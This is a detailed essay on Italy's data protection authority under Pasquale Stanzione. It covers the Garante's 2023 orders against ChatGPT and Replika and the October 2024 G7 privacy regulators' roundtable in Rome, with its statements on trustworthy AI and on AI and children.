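# Pasquale Stanzione and the 2024 G7 data protection authorities roundtable in Rome

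## How the G7's privacy regulators came to generative AI, 2020 to spring 2024

In October 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, and its president, Pasquale Stanzione, hosted the other G7 data protection authorities in Rome. The authorities adopted seven documents, including two on artificial intelligence. One was about AI and children. In the other, the *Statement on the Role of Data Protection Authorities in Fostering Trustworthy AI* (2024), they argued that privacy regulators belong in the governance of AI. The meeting is of interest because governments were then deciding who would supervise AI, and because the Garante had forced ChatGPT offline in Italy the year before.

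Data protection authorities are independent public bodies that enforce privacy law. In the European Union that law is mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and covers almost anything an organisation does with information about an identifiable person, from collecting it to deleting it. Generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, is trained on enormous collections of data. Much of that data is copied from the web, and a good deal of it is about people. So when ChatGPT was released to the public in November 2022, European privacy regulators could already apply the GDPR to it, while the EU's AI Act was still a draft.

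### The Garante and its president

The Garante dates from 1997. A board (*collegio*) of four members runs it, and each chamber of parliament elects two of them for a single seven-year term, according to the Parlamento italiano. The chambers use a limited vote, in which each legislator has fewer votes than there are seats, so that the majority cannot easily take them all. The four members then choose a president and a vice-president from among themselves. The previous board's term expired in June 2019, but the chambers kept postponing the vote until 14 July 2020, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP (2020).

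Under the GDPR, the Garante can open an investigation on its own initiative, demand information, order a company to change how it handles personal data, and restrict or ban that handling. For the most serious breaches, it can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Companies can challenge its decisions in the ordinary courts. The Garante does not license products and has no authority over AI systems that involve no personal data.

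Stanzione was a legal scholar before he became president of the Garante. Blitz Quotidiano, an Italian news site, reported that the new board chose him unanimously on 29 July 2020, the day it took office, and that he was born in 1945 and took his law degree in Naples in 1968. According to his biography on the events site Grenadine, he was professor of private law at the University of Salerno for more than forty years and also dean of its law faculty. He was still president in July 2026. When he presented the Garante's annual report to parliament in July 2023, he described data protection as a means of redistributing power over information and called for new technologies to have a charter that was ethical as well as legal (Stanzione, 2023, *Relazione annuale 2022*).

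The Garante had dealt with AI before ChatGPT. Stanzione's written submission to a committee of the Chamber of Deputies in early 2024, *Indagine conoscitiva sull'intelligenza artificiale*, listed earlier cases: facial recognition for the police in 2020 and 2021, data analysis against tax evasion, predictive medicine, and companies in the gig economy. Italy's highest court upheld one of the gig economy decisions in full in September 2023. The Garante also set up an AI unit in 2021, which Stanzione said no other European authority had done before.

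### A yearly meeting without legal force

The Roundtable of G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities first met in September 2021, during the United Kingdom's G7 presidency. The G7 is an informal group of seven rich democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States). Each country sends a regulator to the Roundtable. Two EU bodies also take part: the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. The Roundtable met in Bonn in 2022 and in Tokyo in June 2023.

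Unlike the other G7 members, the United States has no general federal privacy law and no national authority devoted to privacy. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection and competition agency, represents it at the roundtable. The FTC can pursue a company that misuses personal data, but mostly by showing that the company deceived consumers or treated them unfairly. A European regulator can ask the much broader question of whether the company had any lawful ground for collecting the data.

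The texts the Roundtable adopts are not binding. Its members can act only under their own national or EU law, and ignoring a joint statement does not itself break any rule. But companies can learn from a statement which questions several regulators are likely to ask, and a regulator facing criticism at home can cite it in response.

Between meetings the members work in three groups, on data transfers, emerging technologies and enforcement. The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' 2024 Action Plan, which the regulators endorsed in Tokyo in June 2023, assigned the transfers group to develop "Data Free Flow with Trust", the G7's phrase for letting data cross borders as long as it stays protected. The emerging technologies group was to write a glossary of terms such as anonymisation and a case study on using synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones, to share health information.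 The enforcement group would keep a contact list and look for chances to run joint cases. On generative AI the members promised only to collaborate, contribute to discussions elsewhere and explore how best to protect privacy. They would review their progress in Italy in 2024.

### The order against ChatGPT

By the time of the Tokyo meeting, the Garante had already gone much further. Its case began with a bug that, on 20 March 2023, showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations in place of their own. OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot, confirmed that users might also have seen paying subscribers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their credit cards. The Garante read about the bug in the press and opened an inquiry, according to the decision that closed the case, the *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024*.

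The inquiry quickly moved beyond the leak. On 30 March the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy until further notice, on four grounds. OpenAI did not properly inform people, whether or not they used ChatGPT, that it was collecting their data. It had no legal basis for using those data to train its models. The chatbot sometimes produced false statements about people, which made the processing inaccurate. And although OpenAI's terms reserved the service for people aged 13 and over, it did not check users' ages, so children might receive answers unsuited to their development. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, match these findings to five articles of the GDPR and note that OpenAI had 20 days to respond.

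Stanzione signed the order alone. The Garante's rules allow its president to act by himself in an emergency, but, as the newspaper Il Foglio (2023) explained, the measure would lapse unless the full board confirmed it within a month. The board did so on 8 April. The order restricted the use of data rather than banning ChatGPT itself, but OpenAI could hardly run the service in Italy without processing Italians' data, so it blocked access from the country. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government but maintained that it complied with privacy law, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

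The order's critics in Italy included the lawyer Carlo Blengino. On the mailing list of Nexa, an internet research centre in Turin, he objected that OpenAI did have a privacy notice, and that treating a chatbot's mistakes as inaccurate personal data seriously misunderstood the service. He has a point about the notice, and the Garante later described the problem as the lack of a *suitable* one. His objection about accuracy is less persuasive. A language model generates likely text and does not look up records, but that does not help someone about whom it invents a crime, and other European regulators later sided with the Garante on accuracy.

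OpenAI's managers met the Garante's board by video on 5 April, and six days later the *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* set out nine conditions for ChatGPT's return. The conditions included publishing a notice explaining how OpenAI trained its models on personal data, showing users a link to it before they registered, and running an information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI also had to give people in Italy, including those who had never used ChatGPT, a tool for objecting to the use of their data and another for correcting false statements about themselves, or for having the data erased if correction was technically impossible.

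The condition on legal basis matters most for what came later. Under the GDPR, a company needs one of six grounds to process personal data. OpenAI had relied on its contract with users, a ground that covers only what a company needs to deliver the service. The Garante ruled this out for training and told the company to rely on either consent or "legitimate interest". Legitimate interest allows processing without consent if the company's interest outweighs the effect on the people concerned, who may then object. OpenAI chose this ground, since asking everyone whose name appears on the web for consent would have been nearly impossible. The Garante had left the company to make the assessment and kept its own investigation open, so it had not yet accepted that the ground was valid.

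On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had met the seven conditions due by the end of the month, and the service came back. Its answers were a compromise. On correction, OpenAI said that it was still researching a solution and offered an email address and a form. On age, the Garante had asked for a gate that would turn away anyone who declared an age under 18. OpenAI's gate asked new users for a date of birth, which a child could falsify. It refused those under 13 and admitted those between 13 and 17 once they confirmed that a parent had agreed.

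Progress was slow on the two remaining conditions, an information campaign and real age checks. In May the Garante complained that OpenAI had started the campaign, with newspaper notices and an interview, without agreeing the content first. OpenAI proposed five options for checking age, including Italy's public digital identity system and credit card checks, and pointed out that Europe had no common position on age checks. The Garante replied that the choice was the company's to make. At the end of September OpenAI named Yoti, a British firm, which would check identity documents or estimate a user's age from a selfie. OpenAI put the error in these estimates at 1.79 years. The investigation continued for another year and ended in a fine.

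### From one country's order to common positions

An order that covers only Italy has limited effect on a service that works the same way everywhere. Under the GDPR, if a company has its headquarters in the EU, that country's authority leads the case and the others join in. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU in 2023, so every national authority could open its own case and reach its own result. Daily Sabah (2023) reported that Spain had asked the EDPB to put the matter on its agenda and had announced its own preliminary inquiry. On 13 April, two days after the Garante set its conditions, the EDPB (2023) discussed the Italian case and launched a task force on ChatGPT to help authorities exchange information and cooperate on possible enforcement. According to the minutes of the EDPB's *78th Plenary meeting* (2023), the members also agreed to have one of their expert groups work on generative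 AI in general.

The task force could not decide cases or fine anyone, but it slowly produced shared views. In May 2024 it reported that OpenAI's warnings about unreliable answers helped users avoid misreading them but were "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024). Accuracy had been the Garante's third ground in March 2023, so the report suggests that the Italian objection was not just one authority's misreading of the technology.

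The G7 regulators took up generative AI in Tokyo on 21 June 2023, when they adopted a statement on it. This was the Roundtable's first separate paper on AI, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *G7 DPAs define priorities for the coming year*. The central claim of the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Statement on Generative AI* (2023) is that "current law applies to generative AI products and uses", even while countries write new laws for AI. The regulators also listed their areas of concern. Companies need legal authority to handle personal information in training data, in people's conversations with a model and in its output, and children's data calls for particular care. Developers should guard against attacks that extract personal information from a trained model. What a tool generates about people should be accurate and free of discriminatory effects. People should be able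 to see, correct and erase their data, and to refuse fully automated decisions that significantly affect them.

The regulators also said that developers should practise privacy by design, building safeguards into a product from the start, and record their choices in a privacy impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people concerned. Developers should collect no more data than the task requires. The regulators cited the Italian suspension by name and said it had been lifted after improvements in transparency and individual rights. This was a friendly account from colleagues, including the FTC, given when the measure was less than three months old and the investigation was still open.

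The regulators' central claim, that current law applies to AI, is plainly right about the GDPR, which makes no exception for AI. But "current law" differed among the G7 members, and in the United States it meant chiefly consumer protection law. The regulators also did not say how the law applied to the hardest case, whether a company may copy personal data from the public web to train a model without asking anyone, though they named it as a concern. Their countries' laws differ so much that they probably could not have agreed on more.

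Four months later, the Global Privacy Assembly, a larger body, took a firmer position. Founded in 1979, it brings together data protection authorities from more than 80 countries and adopts non-binding resolutions. The EDPS proposed its *Resolution on Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023), and the 19 co-sponsors included the Garante and every other national member of the Roundtable except the FTC. The Assembly welcomed the Tokyo statement and repeated that existing law applies, but it turned several of the Tokyo concerns into conditions. Developers must establish that a system is legal and safe before they launch it. They may train on personal data only where the purpose requires it, and only after an impact assessment. They need a lawful basis even for data that anyone can read online, should not collect personal data indiscriminately, and should let outside auditors test their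 systems. The members also called on one another to coordinate enforcement. Few of the large models then on the market could have met the launch condition as written, and the Assembly could not enforce it.

Italy took over the G7 presidency and the Roundtable in January 2024. Stanzione told the deputies in his submission that the year's work would concentrate on generative AI. He also said the Garante had been able to act against the companion chatbot Replika, and later ChatGPT, because data protection law governs the core of AI, which is the use of personal data to train algorithms and make automated decisions. He said this would remain true after the AI Act.

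The G7's ministers for industry, technology and digital affairs met in Verona and Trento on 14 and 15 March 2024. They acknowledged that digital technologies, including AI, create risks to personal data. They also wrote that the development and use of AI in the public sector should respect human rights, "including privacy, and protect personal data", and made a similar commitment for digital government services. In these passages, which the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities later quoted in Rome, the ministers did not say which authority should ensure this.

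## The Rome meeting and the case for privacy regulators in AI governance

Three months before the Rome meeting, Stanzione (2024) argued in *Regolare il futuro*, his annual speech to parliament, that the Garante should become Italy's authority for the AI Act. The Act required every EU country to name national supervisors, and Italy was still working on the law to name its own.

On 3 July, he based his case partly on the Garante's record of acting on ChatGPT, Replika and Sora, OpenAI's video generator. He had told deputies earlier in the year that data protection law already governed the core of AI and would continue to do so under the AI Act. In July he added an argument about who should protect rights, borrowed from the Italian political philosopher Norberto Bobbio, who wrote about the limits of majority rule and saw the basic freedoms as a "frontier territory". He argued that if some rights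 are not for a majority to decide, the body that protects them should not depend on the majority of the day. Because AI affects those rights in almost every field, its supervisor should be independent, as the Garante was.

This argument supports giving AI oversight to an independent authority, but not necessarily to the Garante. Italy has other independent regulators, including those for competition and communications, and it could have created a new one. Stanzione's case for the Garante in particular depends on its experience. He mentioned that it had examined an "intelligent" video surveillance system in the city of Trento and had warned the tax authorities against profiling people with inaccurate data copied from the web. He also noted that the AI Act reserves some tasks for data protection authorities. The Act does this for high-risk systems in policing, border control and justice, though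 a country may choose another body that meets the same conditions of independence. At the end of the speech he asked for more staff. In one year the Garante had given parliament and the government more than 70 opinions and hearings, with a workforce he described as small.

The government's AI bill instead named two agencies that answer to the government. AgID, the digital agency, would promote AI and accredit the bodies that check whether systems comply, and ACN, the cybersecurity agency, would supervise the systems themselves. On 2 August the board gave its opinion on the bill, with Stanzione as rapporteur, in the Garante's *Parere su uno schema di disegno di legge recante disposizioni e deleghe* (2024). It took note of the government's choice but stood by what it had told parliament in March and July. As a fallback, it asked for a seat on the committee that would coordinate the authorities,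 a clearer clause protecting its own powers, and a duty on the two agencies to send it any file that touched on data protection and to ask for its opinion. When the Garante hosted the G7 regulators in Rome, where they endorsed a role for privacy regulators in AI governance, the government's bill still favoured AgID and ACN. Parliament kept the two agencies when it passed the law in 2025.

### Three days in October

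The Roundtable opened on 9 October 2024 with a welcome ceremony and a speech by Stanzione. The regulators held their working sessions on 10 and 11 October and finished at Palazzo Poli. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, attended in person, according to the EDPS's *G7 Roundtable 2024* (2024). Canada sent its privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, and Germany's federal authority sent its deputy commissioner, Andreas Hartl (BfDI, 2024). France, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Data Protection Board also took part.

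The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner meets with G7 counterparts to advance global leadership* (2024) describes the Rome meeting as mainly about privacy regulators' role in regulating AI. In one session the Council of Europe, the OECD and three international networks of privacy regulators reported on their discussions of trustworthy AI.

The Garante's *G7 dei Garanti Privacy* (2024) lists the seven documents: a communiqué, an action plan for 2024/2025, the statement on the role of data protection authorities in AI, a statement on AI and children, a comparison of two certification schemes for sending data abroad, a paper on what anonymisation and related terms mean in each country, and an account of cooperation on enforcement. The regulators fulfilled a promise from Tokyo with the terminology paper and the case study on synthetic data, which they published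 separately from the seven.

Ginevra Cerrina Feroni, the Garante's vice-president, told the Italian news agency ANSA that all seven texts had unanimous support. This was easier to achieve because some of them record disagreements without settling them. One, for example, compares certification under the GDPR with the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules, a system that companies join voluntarily. In the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *G7 DPAs’ Communiqué* (2024), the regulators note that both schemes share principles such as purpose limitation and transparency, but differ in their legal foundations, in how people can enforce their rights, and in their rules on independent oversight and government access to data. A few months later, in Privacy Daily's *Global Privacy Harmonization Challenging Italian Data Protection Official Says* (2025), Cerrina Feroni contrasted the GDPR's basis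 in fundamental rights with the other system's reliance on voluntary compliance and flexibility.

### Stanzione's two speeches

In his opening speech, which ANSA reported on 9 October, Stanzione called data protection a precondition of every other right or freedom. He argued that in a society that runs on data, people are "what the internet says we are", so whoever controls the data about a person has power over how that person can live and develop. He added that data protection is also a condition of equality, because it is incompatible with any form of discrimination. This claim is too broad. Data protection law can stop an employer from screening applicants by their health records, but it does little for someone the employer rejects on sight.

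He then warned that without adequate rules "algocracy", or rule by algorithms, could replace the rule of law. He had also used the word in July, when he borrowed the Pope's idea of tempering algocracy with "algorethics", an ethics for algorithms. He did not say at what point a state's use of algorithms becomes algocracy.

He ended by calling for common rules. People exercise the right to data protection largely on the internet, which has no territory, so he argued that a logic of "little homelands" does not suit it. He wanted safeguards to be as uniform as possible across countries, and hoped that all states would recognise data protection as a fundamental human right. The Garante's order against ChatGPT, which applied only in Italy, supports the practical case for uniform safeguards.

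When the sessions ended on 11 October, Stanzione told ANSA that the outcome had exceeded every expectation. He said the G7 countries had different legal systems but shared the idea of a free and democratic society and did not want to obstruct AI. *The person, Constitution must be at centre of AI says Privacy G7* (Santamato, 2024), ANSA's report on the closing press conference, quotes him as saying there was "no opposition to progress". He said the detailed legislation would probably have to become "a little more flexible", as long as it respected the rigour of the Constitution. He urged "maximum caution" over video surveillance, biometric data and the use of algorithms to predict court outcomes.

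The remark about flexibility stands out because it came from the official who had stopped ChatGPT in Italy. Stanzione did not say which legislation he meant or which provisions he would relax. His qualification about the Constitution suggests that he meant the detailed rules and not the right behind them, which ranks above ordinary statutes in Italy and the EU.

His colleagues on the board emphasized different things. Cerrina Feroni said that technology should amplify rights and freedoms without producing new injustices or excessive concentrations of public or private power. (*AI must focus on persons, Constitution says privacy G7* (2024), a shorter ANSA report, attributes these words to her and Stanzione together.) Agostino Ghiglia, by contrast, spoke of letting data circulate more freely, above all to make life simpler for companies. Guido Scorza said that technology often develops faster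 than regulation and pressed for age verification.

Stanzione and Cerrina Feroni ended with a joint appeal for policymakers to recognise the role, skills and independence that privacy authorities "will have to have in AI governance, regardless of political decisions". The appeal seems aimed at the Italian government as much as at the G7, since the government's bill already pointed to AgID and ACN as AI authorities.

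### The statement on trustworthy AI

The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities set out the full case in the *Statement on the Role of Data Protection Authorities in Fostering Trustworthy AI*. Much of the first half cites ministerial declarations, the OECD's and the G20's AI principles, a UNESCO recommendation and the declaration from the United Kingdom's 2023 AI safety summit to show that governments have long accepted that AI must respect privacy. The regulators also repeat their position from Tokyo that existing privacy law applies to generative AI.

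In Rome, the regulators also applied the idea of privacy by design to themselves, arguing that data protection authorities too, "by design, must be included in the governance that is being built". They traced the point to the Roundtable's first communiqué, from 2021. The argument is only an analogy, but it makes some sense. Adding privacy safeguards to a finished product is expensive, and it is similarly hard to make room for a regulator once a law has assigned the tasks to others, as the Garante's requests to amend the Italian bill show.

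The regulators also stress their independence, which they say "guarantees that decisions are impartial". Independence protects a regulator from pressure by ministers or companies, but it cannot guarantee impartiality between privacy and, for example, faster medical research, because the law requires the regulator to defend privacy.

The data protection authorities favour close cooperation with other regulators, such as those for competition, electronic communications and consumer protection, with themselves "at the forefront". They also call for adequate money and staff, but give no figures for what they have or would need.

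The statement closes with five reasons for giving data protection authorities a central role:

- Their work already centres on people and human rights.
- They already apply principles that AI governance also needs, namely fairness, accountability, transparency and security.
- They supervise personal data, which is a core component of AI.
- They can examine both how a system is developed and how it is used, and so can deal with problems at the source, before the technology spreads.
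- They have long experience with organisations that process data.

The Italian cases give mixed support to the regulators' claim about dealing with problems at the source, which is the easiest of their claims to check. When the Garante acted on ChatGPT, the chatbot had been open to the public for four months, and the Garante had learned of the leak from the press. It acted earlier on Sora, sending OpenAI questions in March 2024, months before the company released it. A data protection authority can also ask to see the risk assessment that a company must write before it begins risky processing. But no company needs the authority's approval to launch a chatbot, and an authority with few engineers will often hear about a product when everyone else does. The evidence is therefore stronger for the regulators' statement that they can look at development than for their suggestion that they will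 do so in time.

The authorities' claim to experience is sound, if limited. They list work on facial recognition, tax evasion, the workplace, education, manipulative AI tools aimed at children, and generative AI. They also mention regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. Few other public bodies could have produced such a list in 2024.

### Objections

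The regulators' own statement would seem to give a reason to look beyond data protection law. They acknowledge that AI can expose people to stereotyping, bias and discrimination "even when not directly processing their respective personal data", and they link this to deepfakes and disinformation. They conclude that data protection is more critical than ever, but data protection law is poorly suited to harms that don't involve the victim's data. Suppose an image generator draws nearly every criminal as a man from the same ethnic group. The men it demeans may have no pictures in its training set, so they have nothing to inspect, correct or erase. The law is even less useful against a chatbot that helps someone write malicious software, or against a faulty AI controller in a factory.

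The regulators would answer that personal data are at the core of AI development. An authority that makes a developer examine its training data may reduce stereotypes for everyone, including people who do not appear in the data. This is a fair reply on bias, but it does not help with the malicious software or the factory, where the regulators can only argue that their principles, such as fairness and security, carry over into wider rules on AI. The principles may well carry over, but that does not mean the same regulators should enforce them. Together, these reasons make a good case for giving privacy regulators a place in AI governance, but they do not establish Stanzione's larger claim that one of them should be the lead authority for a law that also covers the safety of machines and medical devices.

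The authorities were also recommending a larger role, and more money, for themselves. They may still be right, and they know their own work better than anyone, but readers can expect good evidence from them. They mostly list their activities. They do not say how long their AI cases took, how often companies changed their conduct, or whether a consumer or product safety regulator would have done worse. The Garante's ChatGPT investigation was still open after more than 18 months. The authorities reply, in effect, that they are independent, since an authority may gain from a wider remit but has nothing to gain from deciding a particular case one way or the other. This answers a suspicion of bias in individual decisions, but it does not help a government decide how to divide its budget.

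These two objections come from analysis of the statement, not from its critics in October 2024. Outsiders did raise a third problem, the overlap between regulators. Tech7 is a group of digital industry associations from the G7 countries, as Anitec-Assinform's *TECH7* (2024) explains. Its paper for the occasion, *G7 Data Protection Authorities Conference* (2024), supports data protection as a source of consumer trust, but complains that authorities in different countries sometimes interpret privacy rules in conflicting ways, which burdens small companies most. The paper adds that new AI rules add complexity where they meet privacy rules, and asks for interpretations that are flexible, risk-based and consistent worldwide.

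The associations plainly have an interest in lighter rules, and they give no example of a conflict. But one could have arisen over ChatGPT in 2023, when each national authority in the EU was free to judge it separately. The associations' remedy is less convincing than their complaint, because a uniform interpretation leaves each authority little room to be flexible.

The regulators propose to handle overlap through cooperation, with themselves in the leading role, but they offer no rule for who decides when a privacy authority and an AI authority disagree about the same system. The Garante's opinion of August 2024 was more practical. It asked for an exchange of files and for a formal opinion whenever a case before AgID or ACN involved personal data, though someone else would still have had to settle any disagreement.

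Ettore Greco of the Istituto Affari Internazionali, a think tank in Rome, argues in *Balancing Privacy and Innovation in AI Adoption across the G7* that legislators wrote most data protection rules before the recent rise of AI and should now reconsider them in part. He wants regulators to apply "a great deal of flexibility" because nobody can predict well where the technology is going. This challenges the regulators' insistence that existing law applies, since a law can apply to a technology and still fit it badly. The regulators did not address this point in their statement, though Stanzione partly conceded it at the press conference.

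Greco observes that the debate on AI rules in the EU and the United States has concentrated on the transparency of algorithms and paid little attention to how developers collect and handle data during development. This gives some support to privacy regulators, who could say that they look at how data is collected and handled.

Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud computing and AI services, funded the think tank's work on this subject, according to IAI's *La roadmap G7 sull’intelligenza artificiale*. That is a reason for caution about the call for flexibility, though Greco also insists that protecting privacy should be a top priority. Scorza, a member of the Garante's board, had the chance to debate the paper on 9 October, the day the Roundtable opened. He was on the panel of a closed event about it with the general manager of Anitec-Assinform and an OECD official, according to the programme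 for IAI's *Responsible AI Adoption* (2024).

### One of five commissioners

The regulators attached a footnote to the communiqué's opening words, "We, the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities", explaining that one of the FTC's five commissioners represented the agency at the meeting. Neither the communiqué nor the EDPS's press release names that commissioner.

Seniority alone cannot explain the footnote, because Germany sent a deputy and has no footnote. A more likely explanation is that FTC commissioners decide by majority vote, so one commissioner cannot commit the others. The footnote seems to indicate that a commissioner had agreed to the text but the agency had not necessarily done so. The regulators did not give a reason, so this is an inference.

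The FTC had sent a commissioner before. Around the Tokyo meeting in 2023, Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter told a symposium that "AI is not a law-free zone", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Japan Privacy Symposium*. But the agency had shown more visible commitment on competition only a week before the Rome roundtable. The G7's competition authorities held their own summit on AI in Rome on 3 October 2024, according to Hogan Lovells' *International antitrust enforcers outline competition concerns in AI markets*, and the FTC announced that its chair, Lina Khan, had joined the other authorities in issuing the summit's communiqué. The contrast fits the agency's powers, which are much clearer on competition than on privacy.

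American support for the statement was weak in other ways too. The regulators cited the EU's AI Act, a Council of Europe convention and the US president's executive order on AI of October 2023 as evidence that governments were turning privacy principles into law. Greco had already pointed out that the executive order left privacy legislation to Congress, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In April 2025 Melissa Holyoak, one of the five FTC commissioners in office in October 2024, said that under its new chairman the agency would "promote AI growth and innovation, not hamper it" with misguided enforcement or excessive regulation, according to The Record's *FTC's Holyoak says agency will avoid 'excessive regulation' of AI development*. She was talking about the FTC's existing powers, but an agency with that approach is unlikely to have led a campaign to give privacy regulators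 more. The United States did stay in the Roundtable, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Membership and outcomes* now lists a second American participant beside the FTC, the Department of Justice's Office of Privacy and Civil Liberties.

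## The statement on AI and children

The *Statement on AI and Children* (2024), the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' other AI text from Rome, deals less with the regulators' own role and more with what companies should do. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, the Roundtable's emerging technologies working group, which the commissioner chairs, drafted the statement. The subject was familiar to the hosts because the Garante's cases against ChatGPT and Replika had both partly concerned children.

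The regulators start from the premise that children are more vulnerable to AI than adults because they understand digital privacy less, are still developing and have little experience of life. This already suggests that education will not be enough, since lessons about privacy can't replace an adult's experience. The regulators support the premise only with a general reference to their "recent experience acting as supervisory authorities", and cite no research or cases. The premise hardly needs proof, but evidence would have strengthened some of the more specific concerns that follow.

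### How AI could harm a child

One of the regulators' worries is that AI systems used to make decisions about children are so complex, and their makers disclose so little about them, that neither children nor their parents know how to challenge the results. They add that this can lead to discriminatory bias. The link is weaker than they suggest, because secrecy does not make software biased. But if a school uses software to sort pupils into ability groups, parents who cannot find out why it put their daughter in the lower group cannot spot a bias or get anyone to correct it.

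The regulators also worry about manipulation and deception. A child may grow attached to a toy or online companion that talks back, and then tell it things she would not tell a stranger, or do what it suggests. Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people, can harm a child even if she never uses AI. Someone else can take an ordinary photo of her and use a program to make a sexual image from it, which the regulators call "image nudification". Better design can make a toy safer for the child who plays with it, but preventing these images requires limits on the image tool or on the people who use it.

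Their remaining concern is training data. Developers may copy children's data from public websites or collect it through connected devices, and the regulators say that this can violate children's privacy and "may lead to harmful consequences", which they do not specify. One likely problem is that parents post pictures of a child, a developer trains a model on them, and by the time the child is old enough to object, the pictures' influence is very hard to remove from the model. The Garante has since worked to prevent developers from training generative AI on information scraped from the web in bulk, and it gave this particular weight in its account of its work in 2025 (Garante, 2026).

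### What the regulators ask for

The regulators address six measures to the "developers and users" of AI systems. "Users" seems to mean the organisations that deploy the systems, since a child or parent could carry out few of the measures.

- Apply privacy by design, above all to products that target children or that children are likely to use.
- Reduce the risks of online addiction, manipulation and discrimination.
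- Protect children from harmful commercial exploitation, including targeting and profiling.
- Design models that are likely to affect children so that they serve children's best interests, with documented limits on the use of children's data in training and on what the model may produce.
- Write a privacy impact assessment, and consider offering separate AI tools made for children.
- Be open about how personal data are used, including in research and development, and adopt models whose results people can trace and explain.

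The phrase about products that children are likely to use is important because it also covers services whose makers say they are for adults only. The last measure is the hardest to meet because, although a developer can explain what data it collects, nobody can fully trace how a large language model arrived at a particular answer.

The regulators also want national and international AI standards bodies to take account of children. This could have more effect than it seems, because companies often build to a standard when the law is vague. The regulators want governments to include digital literacy in their innovation policies too, with training for school staff and lessons for pupils.

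The statement sets no deadline and no age threshold. It refers to "children and young people" without giving an upper age for either group, so the authorities did not have to negotiate one. The main US federal law on children's online privacy protects those under 13, while the GDPR lets each country choose an age between 13 and 16 at which children can consent to online services themselves. Age limits also varied in the Garante's own cases, as OpenAI's terms allowed 13-year-olds to use ChatGPT, while Replika was supposed to be for adults.

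More surprisingly, the regulators never mention age assurance, the methods for estimating or verifying a user's age. The Garante had demanded age checks from OpenAI, and Scorza pressed for them again in Rome. The regulators may have avoided the subject because strict checks require everyone, including adults, to hand over an identity document or a face scan. But a company has to know which users are children to treat them differently, or else make the whole service safe for children. The Roundtable returned to the subject of children in its 2025 and 2026 texts.

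The regulators also do not offer a test of compliance, so a company could formally adopt all six measures and change very little. For example, the regulators want AI systems to "appropriately mitigate" the risk of addiction, but do not say how to measure that risk or how much of it is acceptable.

### Replika and the six measures

The Garante's case against Replika, a chatbot from the American company Luka, provides a real product on which to test the measures. Replika users create a virtual companion that can be a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. On 2 February 2023, eight weeks before the ChatGPT order, Stanzione signed an emergency order that stopped Luka from processing the data of people in Italy, and Luka shut out its Italian users. In June the Garante suspended the order on six conditions, including an age gate, a waiting period to stop a rejected child from trying again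 with a different date of birth, and a plan for keeping out everyone under 18.

The final decision took almost two more years. In the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025*, the board found that Luka was breaking the GDPR on the day of the block. The Garante announced a €5 million fine in *AI*, a press release of 19 May 2025. Luka challenged the decision in court, and in May 2026 the Garante's website still described the case as pending.

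Replika would clearly have failed on privacy by design. Luka said its app had already had an age gate before the block, but the Garante found that sign-up required only a name, an email address and a gender. Even users who told the app they were minors could keep using it, and its replies could be sexually explicit. The Garante concluded that Luka had not assessed in advance what might happen if children signed up. The explicit replies also count against Replika on limits to what a model may produce, although Luka had filters for subjects such as self-harm and murder.

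Luka would have done little better on paperwork. In May 2023 it gave the Garante an undated, unsigned impact assessment, so it could not show that the assessment predated the block. Its privacy policy was only in English. The policy asked children under 13 not to use the service, as US law required, but did not say that teenagers were also excluded.

The case gives no clear answer on the other measures. The Garante made no finding that Replika was addictive or manipulative, or that Luka exploited children commercially. It cited foreign press reports of self-harm linked to the chatbot as a sign of how serious the matter was, without establishing what had caused the harm. Luka said that it did not use conversations for advertising. It did use short extracts from them to improve its model, after removing names and other identifiers. The Garante found no evidence that Luka had settled on a legal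 basis for this before the block, and it opened a separate inquiry into the model's training. The Replika decision therefore hardly tested the danger that the G7 regulators describe most vividly, that a child will become attached to a companion and confide in it.

Part of the reason is that the Garante had to use rules about what data a company collects to address a worry about what a chatbot says to children. It dropped a charge about minors' consent, because Luka did not offer the service to minors and so needed no legal basis for handling their data. It then used the adults-only rule against Luka, on the grounds that by letting children in, the company had collected more data than a service for adults required. This reading of the GDPR is ingenious and probably right, but it is an indirect way to deal with a chatbot that sends sexual messages to a twelve-year-old.

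The Garante tested Replika's new age checks for the 2025 decision and found several faults. A child who had lied about her age to register could later enter her real date of birth and keep her account. A rejected user could get around the 24-hour waiting period by opening a private browser window and giving another email address. If a user said she was under 18, the app asked her to confirm that she was over 18. The Garante gave Luka 30 days to fix these faults and did not accept the lack of a common European standard for age checks as an excuse. Binding conditions had left these gaps after almost two years, so the roundtable's statement, which is not binding and sets no deadline, cannot be expected to do much by itself.

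### Educating children or changing products

In Rome, Stanzione said the authorities agreed on the need for "an adequate digital pedagogy" to encourage minors to use computers and smartphones consciously, Santamato reported. He said children had to learn that what they post spreads across the web and that no right to be forgotten can erase it. He added that "the true reality is that of relationships", not that of Alexa, Siri and the metaverse.

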